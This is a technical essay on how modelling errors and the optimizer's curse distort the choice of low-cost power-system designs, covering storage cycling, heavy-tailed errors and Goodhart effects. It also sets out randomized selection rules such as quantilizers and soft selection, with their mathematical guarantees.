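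Other work also suggests that location is the larger problem. *Opportunities for Hybrid Modeling Approaches in Energy Systems optimization* (2025) describes a European study in which the number of regions mattered more than the time steps. That study needed 33 regions, each with 38 types of renewable plant, to keep the error in total cost below 5%. An error of 5% is ten times the 0.5% cost margin within which Neumann and Brown, in their earlier study, could add or remove 200 GW of onshore wind. A model with that much error can't reliably rank such designs unless most of the error is common to them.

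### Simplified physics and missing constraints

Power flows obey nonlinear equations, which planning models replace with linear ones. The crudest version, the transport model, lets power take any route as long as no line exceeds its capacity. A better one adds Kirchhoff's voltage law, and a third also approximates losses, which grow with the square of the flow. In *Approximating Power Flow and Transmission Losses in Coordinated Capacity Expansion Problems*, Neumann, Hagenmeyer and Brown (2020) optimized a European system with each version, then compared the resulting flows with a full simulation of alternating current.

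| | Transport model | Kirchhoff's laws | Kirchhoff's laws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cost (billion euros a year) | 220.2 | 225.7 | 238.5 |
| Network expansion (terawatt-kilometers) | 216 | 206 | 170 |
| Average error in line flows (MW) | 775 | 207 | 35 |

Leaving out transmission losses makes the optimal grid expansion about 20% too large. It also favors designs that carry wind power across the continent over designs that store power near consumers, because the omitted cost is much larger for the long-distance designs. When losses were included, the optimal plan had more hydrogen storage and more generation close to demand.

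Constraints missing from a model can also affect which design is cheapest. The study of uncertain prices leaves out reserve capacity and the inertia that helps keep a grid stable, and it uses the weather of a single year. Adding a reserve requirement could change the order of the designs only if it cost some of them more than others. A design with many batteries or other controllable plants might meet the requirement at little extra cost, while one with few would need more equipment.

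### Variables with no price

Using a line costs nothing in the transport model, as in the Bangalore model. Neumann and colleagues write that where power is worth the same at both ends of a line, the optimization "yields a random value" for the flow. When they gave lines a constant percentage loss, the model set many of these flows to exactly zero. The full simulation did not reproduce these zero flows.

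PyPSA's example assigns dummy costs of 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour to solar and 0.02 to wind so that the model switches off surplus generation instead of wasting power in storage. These costs also make the solver switch off wind before solar, because it minimizes cost and wind is more expensive, although a comment in the code gives the opposite order. Anyone who used the model to study how often wind farms stand idle would be measuring the effect of an invented difference of one cent per megawatt-hour.

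### Unintended storage cycling

Many governments require renewable sources to supply a set share of electricity, and modelers add this requirement as a constraint. In *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling*, Kittel and Schill (2022) showed that common ways of writing this constraint make wasting power profitable inside the model.

In an hour when demand is 100 MWh and wind and sun could supply more, the model would normally curtail the surplus by switching off some plants, so renewable generation would be 100 MWh. A storage unit that can charge 10 MWh in the hour and returns 80% of what it takes in lets renewable plants generate 102 MWh if it charges 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh at the same time. Consumers still receive 100 MWh, with 92 MWh coming directly from the plants and 8 MWh from storage. The other 2 MWh is lost as heat but counts toward the renewable target, and wasting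 it is cheaper than building another wind turbine.

Whether this pays depends on how the constraint treats storage losses. Let $R$ be renewable generation over the year, $D$ demand, $L$ storage losses and $\varphi$ the required share. Three versions are

$$R \ge \varphi D, \qquad R \ge \varphi (D + L), \qquad R \ge \varphi D + L$$

Wasting one more unit of surplus raises both $R$ and $L$ by one. This moves the system 1 unit closer to the target under $R \ge \varphi D$ and $1-\varphi$ units closer under $R \ge \varphi(D+L)$, but no closer under $R \ge \varphi D + L$. With an 80% target, the 2 MWh in the example contributes 2, 0.4 and 0 MWh toward the target, respectively. The $\varphi(D+L)$ version is closest to how governments usually define their targets. It also produced the most cycling, because each wasted unit helps so little that the model has to waste more.

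Kittel and Schill tested all three versions, along with equivalent constraints on generation or on fossil power, in a simplified model of the German power system with an 80% target. When the constraint ignored losses, the model built less wind capacity and burned more coal, and carbon emissions were 25% higher than when renewables had to cover all losses. When renewables had to cover only 80% of the losses, emissions were 6% higher. Total cost was lower in both cases. Cycling accounts for only part of these differences, because the looser constraints would require less renewable power even without it.

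Modelers told Kittel and Schill that they had seen the problem in 15 of the 21 European models surveyed, though it did not necessarily affect published results. About 96% of the cycling came from storage units charging and discharging in the same hour, which is easy to spot. The rest carried energy from one hour to another, which looks like normal use.

An on-or-off variable can prevent simultaneous charging and discharging, but it turns the linear program into an integer program and still lets the model charge in one hour and waste the energy in the next. Kittel and Schill expect much of the cycling to shift to this pattern, though they did not test it. Removing the overlap after solving can leave schedules far from optimal, according to *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation* (2025). Kittel and Schill recommend making renewables cover all storage losses. In their model,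 this slightly overshoots the 80% target, giving a share of 81.16%.

Storage can also cycle in models without a renewable target. If generation and storage cost nothing to run, losing surplus power by cycling it through storage costs exactly as much as curtailing it. Parzen, Kittel and colleagues studied this in *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (2022), using 124 simulations of a carbon-free German system with wind, solar and hydrogen storage. They raised the running cost of one type of component at a time, from zero to 1,000 euros per megawatt-hour, at three levels of solver accuracy.

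With running costs close to zero, storage charged and discharged at the same time in about 5,200 hours of the year. Stopping this completely required a running cost of 100 euros per megawatt-hour at low accuracy, 10 at medium and 1 at high. The tested costs were a factor of ten apart, so the exact thresholds may be lower. At medium accuracy, PyPSA-Eur's default, a cost of 1 euro per megawatt-hour removed nearly all of the distortion.

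Accuracy matters because a solver can miss savings smaller than its tolerance. The medium setting allows a relative gap of one part in 100,000. In a system that costs 50 billion euros a year, that is 500,000 euros, enough to pay for 50 terawatt-hours of cycling at 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour. PyPSA-Eur's random noise on running costs is also about 0.01 euros per megawatt-hour, so it may not prevent cycling.

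Cycling raised the operating hours of storage by up to 23% and those of renewable plants by up to 5%, but it hardly affected total cost or the capacities that the model built. Parzen and colleagues conclude that planners can ignore this form of cycling if they only want to know what to build, but not if they want to know how much a fuel cell would run. Cycling is a more serious problem under a renewable-share constraint, which makes it a substitute for wind turbines.

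Drawing at random among low-cost designs may not avoid the problem. Suppose every design that meets the target without cycling costs at least 2% more than the modeled minimum. With a slack of 1%, the near-optimal set contains no such design, so every draw relies on cycling. All the candidates have the same kind of negative error, and a random draw helps only to the extent that the error is smaller in some of them than in the exact optimum. Raising the slack to 5% could admit designs that do not cycle, but the set would also contain many that do.

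### Testing whether a difference is spurious

One test is to change the inputs and see whether the ranking changes. In the two-design example, the gap of 20 million euros divided by 20 GW of batteries is 1 euro per kilowatt, so a 1.25% error in the battery price is enough to produce a tie. When several prices are uncertain, the planner can draw many sets of prices and compute the cost of both designs with each set. Both designs need the same draw because, with separate draws, variation in the wind price would be much larger than the cost difference between the designs, which doesn't depend on the wind price.

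Comparing designs across prices also requires keeping their capacities fixed. Optimizing again for each set of prices, as Neumann and Brown did, shows how the best design changes, but not whether one particular design costs less than another. In the fixed-capacity test in PyPSA's example, the gas-only design costs 645,000 euros a year when gas costs 40 euros per megawatt-hour. At 100 euros, it costs 1.52 million, 36% more than the best design for that price, so the choice between them depends on a real difference in fuel cost.

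A planner can test for solver artifacts by solving the same problem again with another random seed, a tighter tolerance or a different algorithm. If the capacities change a lot while the cost stays within the tolerance, the model gives no real reason to choose one result over the other. The planner can also list the hours in which storage charges and discharges at the same time, then add a small running cost and check whether those hours disappear.

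Changing the model's resolution shows whether merging regions or hours causes the cost difference. *Optimal Heat Storage Sizing for District Heating Networks to Maximize Electricity Revenue* (2026) increased the number of representative days and of time segments per day until the best size for a heat store settled. Going from two days to three, or from four segments to five, changed that size by less than 100 cubic meters, though the cost of heat was slightly more sensitive. Other outputs may not be stable just because one is. *Towards time series aggregation with exact error quantification* (2025) notes that the way of merging hours that best preserves total cost may not be best for wind production or unmet demand. A test of two nearly tied designs therefore needs to track the cost gap between them.

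A more detailed model may be too slow to optimize but still fast enough to evaluate a few finalists, because their capacities are already fixed. Frysztacki and colleagues used this approach with 1,250 locations, and Neumann and colleagues used it with the full equations for alternating current. Neumann and Brown used a related method in their study of prices. Each run took about five minutes with 37 locations and about five hours with 128. They ran the larger model for only 15 of the 500 sets of prices, then used the differences between the two models to correct the other results. A correction affects the choice between two finalists only if it differs between them.

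The detailed model can reveal only errors that it does not share with the coarse one. If both models contain the same wrong turbine price, or the same renewable-share constraint that rewards cycling, both can produce the same wrong design. Frysztacki and colleagues' test grid also had only about a quarter of the locations in the original data, and they expect the shortages to grow at full detail.

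## What the lowest of many uncertain cost estimates tells you

Tests like these can expose a wrong price or a solver artifact, but some errors will remain, and the planner won't know which designs they favor. The planner can still work out how the lowest of many uncertain estimates behaves on average, and whether a different choice would cost less.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three designs have the same true cost, and the model's error for each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true cost, because it is the one with the most negative error. If the standard deviation is 2% of total cost, the planner should expect the chosen design to cost 1.7% more than the model predicted.

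James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the **optimizer's curse** in 2006. They wrote about maximizing value, so the signs are reversed here, where the aim is to minimize cost. The expected disappointment grows with the number of equal options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.54 for ten, according to a table reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). Picking one of the three designs without looking at the estimates would bring no disappointment on average, but it would also save nothing, since all three cost the same.

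Smith and Winkler also considered three options with equally spaced true values. An error in their simulation understated the disappointment, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. The gaps and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Gap between neighboring options | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
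|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of one standard deviation, the correct figure is more than twice the original. So the curse fades more slowly as the options move apart than the 2006 article suggested.

The result doesn't require normal or independent errors. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that assumes only that each estimate is unbiased. In terms of cost, let $x^*$ be the design with the lowest modeled cost and $x^\circ$ the one with the lowest true cost. Then

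$$T(x^*) - M(x^*) \;\ge\; T(x^\circ) - M(x^*) \;\ge\; T(x^\circ) - M(x^\circ)$$

The left inequality holds because no design is truly cheaper than $x^\circ$, and the right inequality holds because no design has a lower modeled cost than $x^*$. The last expression averages zero, so the disappointment on the far left can't be negative on average. The same bias appears in planning models, which search a continuous space rather than a short list. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

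The optimizer's curse is weaker when the designs' cost estimates share errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equal, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too low, and the lower of the two is too low by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are equally likely to be too low or too high together, so the chosen option's estimate is correct on average.

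### How much of the winner's advantage is real

Real designs differ in true cost as well as in error. Suppose $N$ designs have normally distributed true costs with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the model adds independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The modeled costs then have standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. Let $k$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is 0.85 for $N=3$ and 2.51 for $N=100$. By symmetry, the lowest modeled cost is on average $k\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ below $m$.

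Only part of that gap is real. True differences account for a share $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance in modeled cost, and for normal variables the expected true cost of a design with modeled cost $M$ is

$$E[T \mid M] = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(M - m)$$

Applying this to the winner splits its apparent advantage over an average design into two parts:

$$\text{true advantage} = \frac{k\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{disappointment} = \frac{k\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

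The table uses a true spread of 0.5% of cost and an error of 2%, which are plausible figures for a crowded near-optimal set.

| Number of designs | Apparent advantage | True advantage | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.19% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 0.30% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 0.39% | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | 0.59% | 9.4% |

Among 100 designs, the one with the lowest estimated cost looks 5.2% cheaper than average but is really only 0.30% cheaper. The design that is truly cheapest would be about 1.25% below average, so choosing by the model achieves roughly a quarter of the possible saving. In PyPSA's small power system, the real saving is about 25 million a year, which is about 390 million less than the model estimates.

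Comparing more designs leads to a better choice but a less accurate cost forecast. Each extra percentage point of real saving adds 16 points to the amount by which the true cost exceeds the forecast, because the error variance is 16 times the variance of true costs. Under these assumptions, the real saving never shrinks as more designs are compared, even with a million.

Correlated errors make the model more useful than the table suggests. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of 0.9, the formulas should use only the tenth of the error variance that the designs don't share. With 100 designs, the true advantage then rises to 0.78% and the disappointment falls to 1.2%.

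### Why the lowest estimate can still be the best bet

In the formula for $E[T \mid M]$, a lower modeled cost always means a lower expected true cost. A larger error flattens the slope but never reverses it. So if the errors are normal and exchangeable, meaning that no design is more prone to error than any other, the design with the lowest modeled cost is the best bet. (This assumes that the planner has no other information about which designs are cheaper.)

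If the planner instead picks at random from the ten cheapest of the 100 designs, the modeled cost is on average 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.51 for the winner. The random pick's true advantage is therefore about 0.21%, so it costs about 0.09% more than the winner, or between 7 and 8 million a year in the small power system. Its disappointment is 3.4% rather than 4.9%, but only because its estimate was higher to begin with, and the system itself still costs more.

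The statistician Andrew Gelman draws the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, saying that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. A planner who wants a realistic budget can raise the lowest cost estimate toward the average and still build that plan. A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, supports this. It compares 30 charities whose true effects have twice the standard deviation of the estimation errors. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 25% too high, but the top-ranked charity was actually the best in a narrow majority of runs, and titotal still recommends choosing it.

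Near-ties are where the bias in the winner's estimate is largest, according to Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*. They simulated randomized experiments with two treatments, running each setting 20,000 times, and measured both the bias and the regret, which is the loss from deploying the worse treatment. Their formula for regret carries over to two designs whose true costs differ by $D$. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two model errors, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the normal distribution function and density, choosing the lower estimate gives

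$$\text{expected loss} = D\,\Phi(-D/\tau), \qquad \text{disappointment} = \tau\,\varphi(D/\tau)$$

A coin flip loses $D/2$ on average. All the figures below are in multiples of $\tau$.

| True cost gap | Disappointment | Loss, lower estimate | Loss, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Choosing the design with the lower estimate loses at most 0.17τ on average, where τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates' errors. The expected loss is zero when the true costs are equal, even though that is where the chosen design's true cost exceeds its estimate by the most on average. If two designs differ by 0.5% in true cost and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2%, choosing the lower estimate loses 0.21% on average, slightly less than the 0.25%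 lost by a coin flip.

Berman and colleagues also tested sample splitting, which uses half the data to choose a treatment and the other half to estimate its value. This nearly removes the bias in the estimate, but it increases regret because the choice is based on less data. They recommend choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected estimate when the aim is to minimize regret.

### Designs with unequal errors

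The case for the lowest estimate weakens when some designs have much larger errors than others, because a design with a large error is more likely to look extremely cheap. In a second simulation, titotal made the errors of 15 of the 30 charities four times as large and left the true effects unchanged. One of those 15 ranked first 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the best of the 15 well-measured charities instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

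The normal model gives a similar result for power systems. Suppose again that the true costs of 100 designs have a standard deviation of 0.5%, but the model's error is 1% for half of them and 4% for the other half.

| Choice | True advantage over an average design |
|---|---|
| Lowest modeled cost | 0.14% |
| Random pick from the ten cheapest | 0.09% |
| Random pick from the thirty cheapest | 0.14% |
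| Lowest modeled cost among the well-modeled half | 0.50% |

The exact optimizer chooses poorly because it almost always returns a badly modeled design. Picking at random from the ten designs with the lowest estimated costs is even worse, because nearly all ten are badly modeled too. Widening the pool to the lowest thirty includes more well-modeled designs, but does no better than taking the exact minimum. Knowing which estimates to trust does improve the choice.

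Modeled cost can even rank the designs in the wrong order. In this example, a design that looks 2% cheaper than average is actually expected to be 0.20% cheaper, while one that looks 5% cheaper is expected to be only 0.08% cheaper, because an estimate that low almost certainly belongs to a design whose cost is badly modeled.

Choosing the lowest estimate works even less well if the worst designs have the largest errors. In *Whether or Where*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that a trained scoring model rates highest. They assume that true quality is bounded and that the scoring error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that depends on the answer's true quality. As N grows, the expected quality of the selected answer approaches the quality level at which the errors are largest.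 If that level is below average, selection with a large enough N does worse on average than a random choice.

At extreme scores, a wider error distribution matters more than a better answer. The log-probability of a normal error falls with the square of the error divided by the variance, so doubling the standard deviation makes a huge score far more likely, while a modest improvement in quality helps much less. Gui and colleagues simulated six settings in which the worst candidates had the largest errors. In four of them, quality clearly fell before N reached 512, and the largest fall left it below the quality from random selection. In one of these four, the scores still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time, so good average accuracy does not rule out this failure.

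### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. An error of ten standard deviations practically never happens with a normal distribution, but with a heavy-tailed one it is merely rare, and a search through many designs can find it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, modelled a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and studied how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and the true value has a much thinner tail, the average returns to that of the whole population, so the selection achieves nothing. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error's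 tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

This also applies to random selection. Kwa and colleagues point out that choosing above a threshold can represent an agent that takes a random acceptable action. A planner who picks at random from all designs below a cost cap is such an agent. If the errors in the cost estimates are heavy-tailed, lowering the cap far enough makes the pick no better than an average design, so any protection comes from keeping the cap loose.

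Gui and colleagues explain the role of the error distribution's tail by asking how much rarer slightly larger errors are. A very high score could come from an excellent option with a large error or a poor option with a slightly larger one.

- For normal errors, the slightly larger error becomes ever less likely by comparison, so an extreme score is strong evidence of an excellent option. Selection keeps improving as N grows.
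- For Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially, the ratio of the two probabilities settles at a constant. Selection improves up to a plateau.
- For heavy-tailed errors, the ratio approaches one. An extreme score then carries almost no information about quality, and the expected quality of the top pick returns to the average.

They also prove that the top pick never gets worse as N grows if the errors are independent of quality and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors.

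In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, drawn from Student's t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality began to fall before the number of candidates, N, reached 512. This happened at every level of accuracy tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the distribution almost normal, quality was still rising at 512, though in theory it must eventually fall. A planner who tests a few hundred designs and finds no harm therefore can't conclude that a search over millions is safe.

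*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a still stronger effect when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true goal. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so a better score predicts a worse result.

These results mostly assume that errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. That can't be true of every kind of dependence, since the normal errors in Gui and colleagues' example are light-tailed and still push selection below random. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample. True value is standard normal, options with a value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard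 deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Every estimate is unbiased, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with lucky errors. (They give the limiting average value as 0. The calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range, but either way selection can't reach the best options.)

It is an open question whether planning models have heavy-tailed errors. Neumann and Brown used bounded price ranges, so errors drawn from those ranges can't have heavy tails. But mistakes in data or code, such as the apparently wrong building cost for lignite in PyPSA's example, are rare and can be very large.

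Such mistakes can make random selection the better rule. The earlier example had 100 designs with a true spread of 0.5% and ordinary errors of 2%. If each design also has an independent 1% chance of a gross mistake that makes it look another 15% cheaper, there is a 63% chance that at least one design is flawed. When that happens, the exact optimizer almost always picks a flawed design. Its overall average true advantage falls from 0.30% to about 0.13%. A random pick from the ten designs with the lowest estimates usually avoids the flawed ones and has an average advantage of about 0.19%.

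That benefit depends on drawing from the ten cheapest designs rather than from every design within a slack of 1%, and on few designs sharing the same mistake. The flawed design typically looks about 10% cheaper than its nearest rival, so it is the only one within a slack of 1% or even 5%, and a random draw from that set always returns it. If one mistake affects twenty similar designs, all ten of the cheapest will have it. The exact optimizer then at least picks the best-looking of the twenty, for a true advantage of about 0.23%, compared with 0.09% for the random pick.

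### Errors that grow in unusual designs

A model can be accurate for ordinary designs and badly wrong for unusual ones. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how an optimizer ends up choosing a design where the model is badly wrong. In their example, a decision-maker chooses a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak of $y$ at $t_0$, then falls linearly to zero at $t = 1$. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over all values of $t$.

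If $t_0$ is 0.99, the line fits almost everywhere, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak. But the line keeps rising to the end of the range, so the optimizer chooses $t = 1$. The model predicts a benefit of 99.5% of the peak there, but the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to fresh data is identical to the first, so it doesn't expose the problem.

Random selection works very well here if the slack is wide enough. The line is proportional to $t$, so accepting everything within 10% of the best predicted benefit means drawing $t$ uniformly from 0.9 to 1.

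| Slack below the best prediction | Average true benefit, share of peak |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact optimizer) | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

The flawed region covers the last hundredth of the range. If the slack is much narrower than that, nearly all the plans the planner draws from lie in the flawed region. If the slack is ten times as wide as the region, only a small share do. In real problems, the width of the region is unknown. Bastani and colleagues also note that realistic problems have many dimensions, which leaves much more room for such errors than a single line does.

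Researchers tested a realistic case with simulated refugee data, where the task was to assign people to cities so that as many as possible would find work. They built the data so that every assignment was equally good. The standard method, which uses a fitted model both to optimize the assignment and to judge the result, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those published gains may still be real, and one of the research groups has since established improvements with a method that doesn't depend on the model. The optimized assignment did no harm in the simulation, since it was as good as any other.

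Studies often calculate the gain from a decision with the same kind of model they used to choose it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 articles in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the gain. Of these, 53 calculated the gain with a model from the same family as the one used to choose the decision, and 35 used the very same model.

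Energy planners face a similar problem when they optimize fully renewable systems. Their cost data and operating experience come from existing grids, which look very different from the modeled designs. The solver also tends to pick corner designs, which adds to the risk. If errors grow with distance from familiar systems, the modeled minimum and many of its near neighbors are likely to lie where the model is least reliable.

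## Rules for choosing at random, and what they guarantee

A planner who distrusts the model but can't locate its mistakes could choose partly at random. The four main ways to do this all favor designs that look cheap, without guaranteeing that the one that looks cheapest is chosen. They differ in how much looking cheap raises a badly flawed design's chance of being chosen.

### Four ways to draw a design

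Jessica Taylor proposed the **quantilizer** as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximize a score. It starts from a **base distribution**, a trusted probability distribution over designs, in which design $x$ has probability $\gamma(x)$. For a chosen fraction $q$, the steps are:

1. Rank all designs in the base distribution by modeled cost.
2. Starting from the cheapest, keep designs until their base probabilities add up to $q$.
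3. Draw one of the kept designs at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If the base consists of 1,000 equally likely designs from engineering firms, a 10% quantilizer ($q=0.1$) picks at random from the 100 with the lowest modeled cost. With $q=1$ it ignores modeled cost, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an exact optimizer over the base designs. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer with a human base as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

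Some base distributions are too large to list. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests drawing $1/q$ designs from such a distribution and returning the best, which roughly approximates a $q$-quantilizer. On average, the best of ten draws is 9% of the way down the base ranking, while a 10% quantilizer's pick is 5% of the way down.

**Soft selection** keeps every base design in play but gives cheaper ones more weight:

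$$P(x) \propto \gamma(x)\, e^{-M(x)/\theta}$$

The temperature $\theta$ is an amount of money. If two designs have the same base probability and one costs $\theta$ less, the cheaper one is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be chosen. A high temperature leaves the base distribution almost unchanged, and a temperature near zero gives exact optimization.

A **uniform draw from the near-optimal set** picks a design at random from all those within the slack, and it needs no base distribution. With more than a few capacities, the usual method is a random walk. Starting from any point in the set, the computer draws a line through it in a random direction, finds the two points where the line leaves the set, and jumps to a random point between them. After enough jumps, the walk is equally likely to be anywhere in the set.

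**Optimization under freshly perturbed costs** adds new random noise to the prices for each decision, then solves the problem exactly with an ordinary solver. In the earlier comparison, design A had 20 GW of batteries, design B had 9 GW of hydrogen storage, and A looked 20 million euros cheaper. If the battery and hydrogen prices each receive normal noise with a standard deviation of 2%, the solver chooses A in about 67% of draws and B in 33%. Noise on the wind price changes both designs' costs equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

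Soft selection and perturbed costs are the same rule when the noise is Gumbel. If a computer adds independent Gumbel noise of scale $\theta$ to each design's score, which is the negative of its modeled cost $M(x)$, and returns the design with the highest total, it returns design $x$ with probability exactly proportional to $e^{-M(x)/\theta}$. The planner would get the same probabilities by drawing an independent exponential waiting time for each design, with rate $e^{-M(x)/\theta}$, and taking the design with the shortest wait. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this equivalence to select answers from a language model. The noise protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the scoring model, and it also limits how far selection exploits the scoring model's errors.

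Unlike noise on each design's total, noise on a technology's price affects all designs that use that technology. The solver still returns corner designs, with their many zeros. Price noise also helps only against errors of about its own size. If a data mistake made A look another 500 million cheaper, the solver would choose A in practically every draw. Such a mistake is a **persistent error**, meaning that it stays the same each time the planner evaluates the design, so averaging over many noisy evaluations removes the noise but not the mistake.

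### The 1/q guarantee

Step 3 of the quantilizer rescales the kept probabilities so that they add up to one. Since they added up to $q$, the rescaling divides each by $q$. All other designs get probability zero. So for every design,

$$P_q(x) \le \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}$$

(If keeping the last design in full would take the total above $q$, that design gets only the remaining probability, which is still within the limit.)

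Now let $h(x)$ be the hidden harm of a design, such as the amount by which its true cost exceeds its modeled cost, or zero if it doesn't. Because $h$ is never negative, multiplying the inequality by $h(x)$ and adding up over all designs gives

$$E_q[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, E_\gamma[h]$$

The expected harm from a 10% quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that from a plain draw from the base, and for a 1% quantilizer the factor is 100. The proof doesn't depend on which designs are harmful or how cheap they look, so the bound also covers errors nobody has thought of.

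Suppose 0.1% of the base designs have a large hidden cost, and all of these look cheaper than every sound design. The exact optimizer returns a flawed design every time. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the cheapest tenth of the base. Flawed designs make up 1% of that tenth, so it returns a flawed design 1% of the time. If some of the flawed designs look expensive, the chance is lower. Taking the cheapest of ten random draws does equally well here, because the result can be flawed only if at least one of the ten draws is.

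If each flaw adds a hidden 50% to a plan's expected cost, the average hidden cost across the base distribution is 0.05%. The optimizer's pick costs 50% more than expected. The 10% quantilizer's pick costs at most 0.5% more on average, but at that limit one project in 100 would still run 50% over.

The guarantee is much less useful for ordinary errors. If base designs have an average hidden cost of 3%, it only limits the average for a 10% quantilizer to 30%.

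Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the lowest expected modeled cost of all rules that never make a design more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base. It does this by starting with the design with the lowest modeled cost and working upward, giving each design as much probability as the limit allows until the probability is used up. A rule that exceeds the limit for even one design loses the guarantee, since all the harm might be in that design.

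Soft selection has no such limit unless modeled costs are bounded. Suppose 0.1% of designs in the same base are flawed, all sound designs have the same modeled cost, and flawed ones look 15% cheaper. At a temperature of 5% of total cost, a flawed design has $e^3 \approx 20$ times the weight of a sound one, and the rule returns a flawed design 2% of the time. At a temperature of 2%, a flawed design has about 1,800 times the weight, and the rule returns one 64% of the time. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so once a flawed design is in the top fraction, looking even cheaper does not make it more likely to be chosen.

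Soft selection limits only an average, so it can still greatly increase the probability of a few designs. It minimizes $E_P[M] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\gamma)$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean of $\log(P(x)/\gamma(x))$ over draws from $P$. A 10% quantilizer has a divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. With the same divergence in this example, soft selection would return a flawed design 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

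### A better bound for ordinary errors

If large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, a much tighter bound holds. Let $u(x) = T(x) - M(x)$ be the amount by which the model underestimates a design, and suppose that across the base distribution $u$ averages zero and satisfies

$$E_\gamma[e^{\lambda u}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition with equality. Since $e^{\lambda u}$ is positive, the $1/q$ guarantee applies to it, and Jensen's inequality gives

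$$e^{\lambda E_q[u]} \;\le\; E_q[e^{\lambda u}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$, which is $\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}/\sigma$, leads to

$$E_q[u] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}$$

The table compares this with the chance of a flaw in the earlier example, using a $\sigma$ of 2% of total cost.

| Fraction $q$ | Factor $1/q$ | Chance of a flawed design, if 0.1% of the base is flawed | Limit on average underestimate |
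|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 7.4% |

Going from a 10% quantilizer to a 0.1% quantilizer adds only three percentage points to the possible underestimate from ordinary errors, but it raises the chance that the chosen plan has a rare flaw from 1% to 100%. The main reason to choose a large $q$ is therefore to avoid rare, gross mistakes. If errors are heavy-tailed, the square-root bound fails and only the factor-of-$1/q$ bound still holds.

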